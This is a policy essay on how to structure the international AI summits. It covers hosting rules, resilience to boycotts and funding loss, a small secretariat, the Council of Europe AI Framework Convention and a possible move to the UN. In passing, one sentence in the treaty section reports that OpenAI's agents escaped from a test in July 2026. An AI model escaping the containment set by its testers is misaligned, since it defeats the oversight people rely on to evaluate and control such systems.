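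In most of the precedents with a permanent secretariat, governments first signed a treaty or agreement, and the resulting organisation then ran the meetings. The AI summits began with meetings, so the agreement and the organisation would have to come later. Starting with meetings keeps early costs low, but governments that already attend for free would have to be persuaded to give up some control and start paying.

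Under the memo's hosting rule, only Track 1 members could host the summit, which would exclude Switzerland, the 2027 host. Yet the memo recommends neutral venues, as does *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI site that names Switzerland as a possible host. The rule would also exclude every African and Latin American country, since none is on the memo's list of Track 1 members. Letting any endorsing state bid, with Track 1 choosing among the bids, would solve both problems.

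### Three shocks

A permanent structure is worth creating only if it helps when something goes wrong. Three likely shocks are a boycott by a great power, a host that drops safety from the agenda, and a loss of funding.

| Design | A great power boycotts | The host drops safety | Money disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-led summits, as now | The summit goes ahead with less coverage of frontier developers | Nobody can stop the host, but the next one can reverse the decision | One meeting is at risk |
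| Two tracks and a small shared team | Track 2 continues, but Track 1 loses much of its purpose | The committee can keep safety on the agenda if its members agree | Willing members can make up the difference |
| Formal secretariat with an agreed budget | Staff keep working, unless the absent power was paying for them | Staff keep tracking earlier promises | Staff lose their jobs, and their knowledge goes with them |
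| UN dialogue and panel | A majority can renew both | Safety competes with development for attention | Both depend on donors and a shrinking UN budget |

Under the present arrangement, meetings continue despite a boycott. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, and India still held a larger summit a year later. A Track 1 without the United States or China would be harder to justify, because its purpose is to bring together the states behind the most advanced models.

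A great power could do more damage to a permanent body by staying in it than by leaving. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals system as a member, by refusing to approve new judges. If Track 1 worked by consensus, a hostile member could reject every candidate to run the secretariat, or hold up its budget until the others removed a subject from the agenda. Host-led summits give a hostile government fewer things to block. Washington could not have stopped the Paris summit by refusing to approve its budget, because France was paying.

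A secretariat helps most when a host loses interest in safety. After the Paris summit, no office was responsible for asking what had happened to the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Even a secretariat with two employees could publish a yearly list of earlier promises and what each government had done about them. METR did something similar for the companies' promises, but it could not require a government to reply.

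The memo's shared agenda would offer weaker protection than it seems to, because hosts would keep final authority over what their summits produce. A host could discuss advanced AI for two days and then publish a declaration about skills. If the committee had existed in February 2026, American officials could also have pressed it to remove safety from the agenda for several years. With no shared agenda in place, Switzerland was free to bring the subject back by itself.

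Funding is already fragile. In June 2025 the Swiss departments were about 2 million francs short and wrote that Switzerland could not host the summit unless they found the money. By December, sponsors and other partners had promised enough. Without that money, the series would have needed another host but would have lost no permanent employees.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared team of ten people costs 2 million francs a year. If the 16 possible members split this equally, each pays 125,000 francs, and one departure raises the others' bills by about 8,300. If members pay according to the size of their economies, the United States might owe about a third, and its departure could eliminate three of the ten jobs. Equal shares would make the team easier to protect, and most of these governments could afford them. In the research on survival, however, organisations with more than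 50 staff fare better, and a team of ten would fall well short of that.

The International AI Safety Report could be a model for getting a secretariat's benefits with less risk of being blocked. Britain houses the report's staff, and the 2026 edition did not need American consent to be published when the United States declined to back it. A few willing governments could similarly pay for a small office that keeps records and organises technical meetings. Opponents could ignore the office's work but could not use a budget vote or an appointment to stop it. China might distrust an office run by Western governments, so it would help if Switzerland or Singapore housed it.

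### Would a treaty hold better?

The natural test is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. China did not take part in the negotiations, which involved 55 countries according to Schneider, who led them.

States that join the convention must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have a way to complain and enough information to contest its decisions. States must also assess and reduce risks, consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, and report their progress to a conference of the parties.

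The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could disagree about whether the research exemption covers an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

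The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the same obligations or address the risks in other ways. American negotiators had reportedly wanted to leave the private sector out. Schneider presents the resulting leeway as a strength, because it lets countries with different legal systems join. It also lets a government regulate a developer strictly or very lightly while remaining a party.

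| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Convention opens in Vilnius; ten sign, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign, on the second day of the Paris summit |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein signs |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland signs |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina becomes the 18th signatory |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia signs |
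| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania becomes the 21st signatory |

These dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* and CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025). The Council of Europe (2026) reported the total of 21 when Albania signed. Signing alone mainly shows an intention to join.

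The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Canada, Japan, Israel and Iceland were among those that had signed but not ratified. The convention was not in force in mid-June 2026. It probably still is not, because the fifth ratification would have had to arrive by the end of August for it to be in force now.

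The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified. Ratification would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which the Trump administration has shown no interest in seeking. In January 2026 it ordered withdrawal from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of legal advisers. The administration's wider hostility to international AI governance makes ratification very unlikely before 2029.

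In states that accept binding law, courts can cite it and new governments inherit the duty to follow it. But a party can leave the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with a few months' notice, and in the EU the convention largely repeats what the AI Act already requires. According to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, though such strong support is easier to win for rules that change little at home.

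A stricter treaty on frontier models would face the same difficulty more severely. The states whose developers matter most could stay out, or ask for exemptions until the treaty no longer constrained them. In their non-binding promises in Seoul, companies agreed to do more than the convention requires of a frontier developer. Binding law cannot produce an agreement between Washington and Beijing, though it would protect one better than a declaration could.

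Andrey's precedents include the Basel Committee, which falls between a treaty and a declaration. The committee dates from 1974 and since 1988 has written standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. Its decisions have no legal force, but it has a permanent secretariat, and the United States and China both belong. National supervisors turn the standards into rules that banks must obey, though American regulators have repeatedly delayed the latest ones. The system works as well as it does because supervisors already have power over their own banks. Most governments have no comparable authority over AI developers, so a "Basel for AI" would need national laws as well as an office in Geneva.

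### Staying informal, or moving to the UN

One argument for leaving the summits as they are is that their format makes it easier for governments to take part. Velasco and colleagues themselves credit the flexible format with winning early support, because each host could shape an event it cared about. An American administration that rejects global governance can send a delegation to a two-day meeting, but would probably oppose a permanent institution, as it opposed the members of the UN panel. Negotiating membership rules could also reopen the question of China's participation, which Britain settled in 2023 by inviting China to only part of the meeting.

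However, informality has helped the meetings much more than their results. Each new host can choose subjects that suit its economy and not follow up on earlier promises. A small office with voluntary funding would reduce this problem without asking Washington to accept a new authority. The case against even a small office is weak, since its work would cost less than a single summit.

Others would end the series and move its work to the UN, an idea some European officials raised after Paris. The argument has since become stronger. The Paris and New Delhi summits took up development, skills and access, which UN members also discuss, and the UN now has its own AI dialogue and scientific panel. This overlap is hard on small countries, whose ministries have too few AI specialists to attend every meeting. Every state also has a seat at the UN by right, while attending a summit depends on the host's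 invitation.

The UN is a poor replacement for the summits on frontier models. The United States has endorsed declarations at three of the four summits but voted against the UN panel's members. The summits have also obtained detailed safety promises from companies, which the Dialogue has not. The UN could take over most of what the memo assigns to Track 2, leaving a smaller series of summits to concentrate on Track 1. Both great powers might find a short meeting on advanced AI more useful than another general declaration, but it could also be easier for them to refuse.

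Timing is another reason not to end the summit series in June. The Dialogue has no session scheduled after May 2027, and governments will not review its future before September. If they ended the summits in Geneva and then failed to renew the Dialogue, they would have neither forum. The Emirates' offer to host in 2028 lets governments wait for the UN's decision before deciding whether to end the summits.
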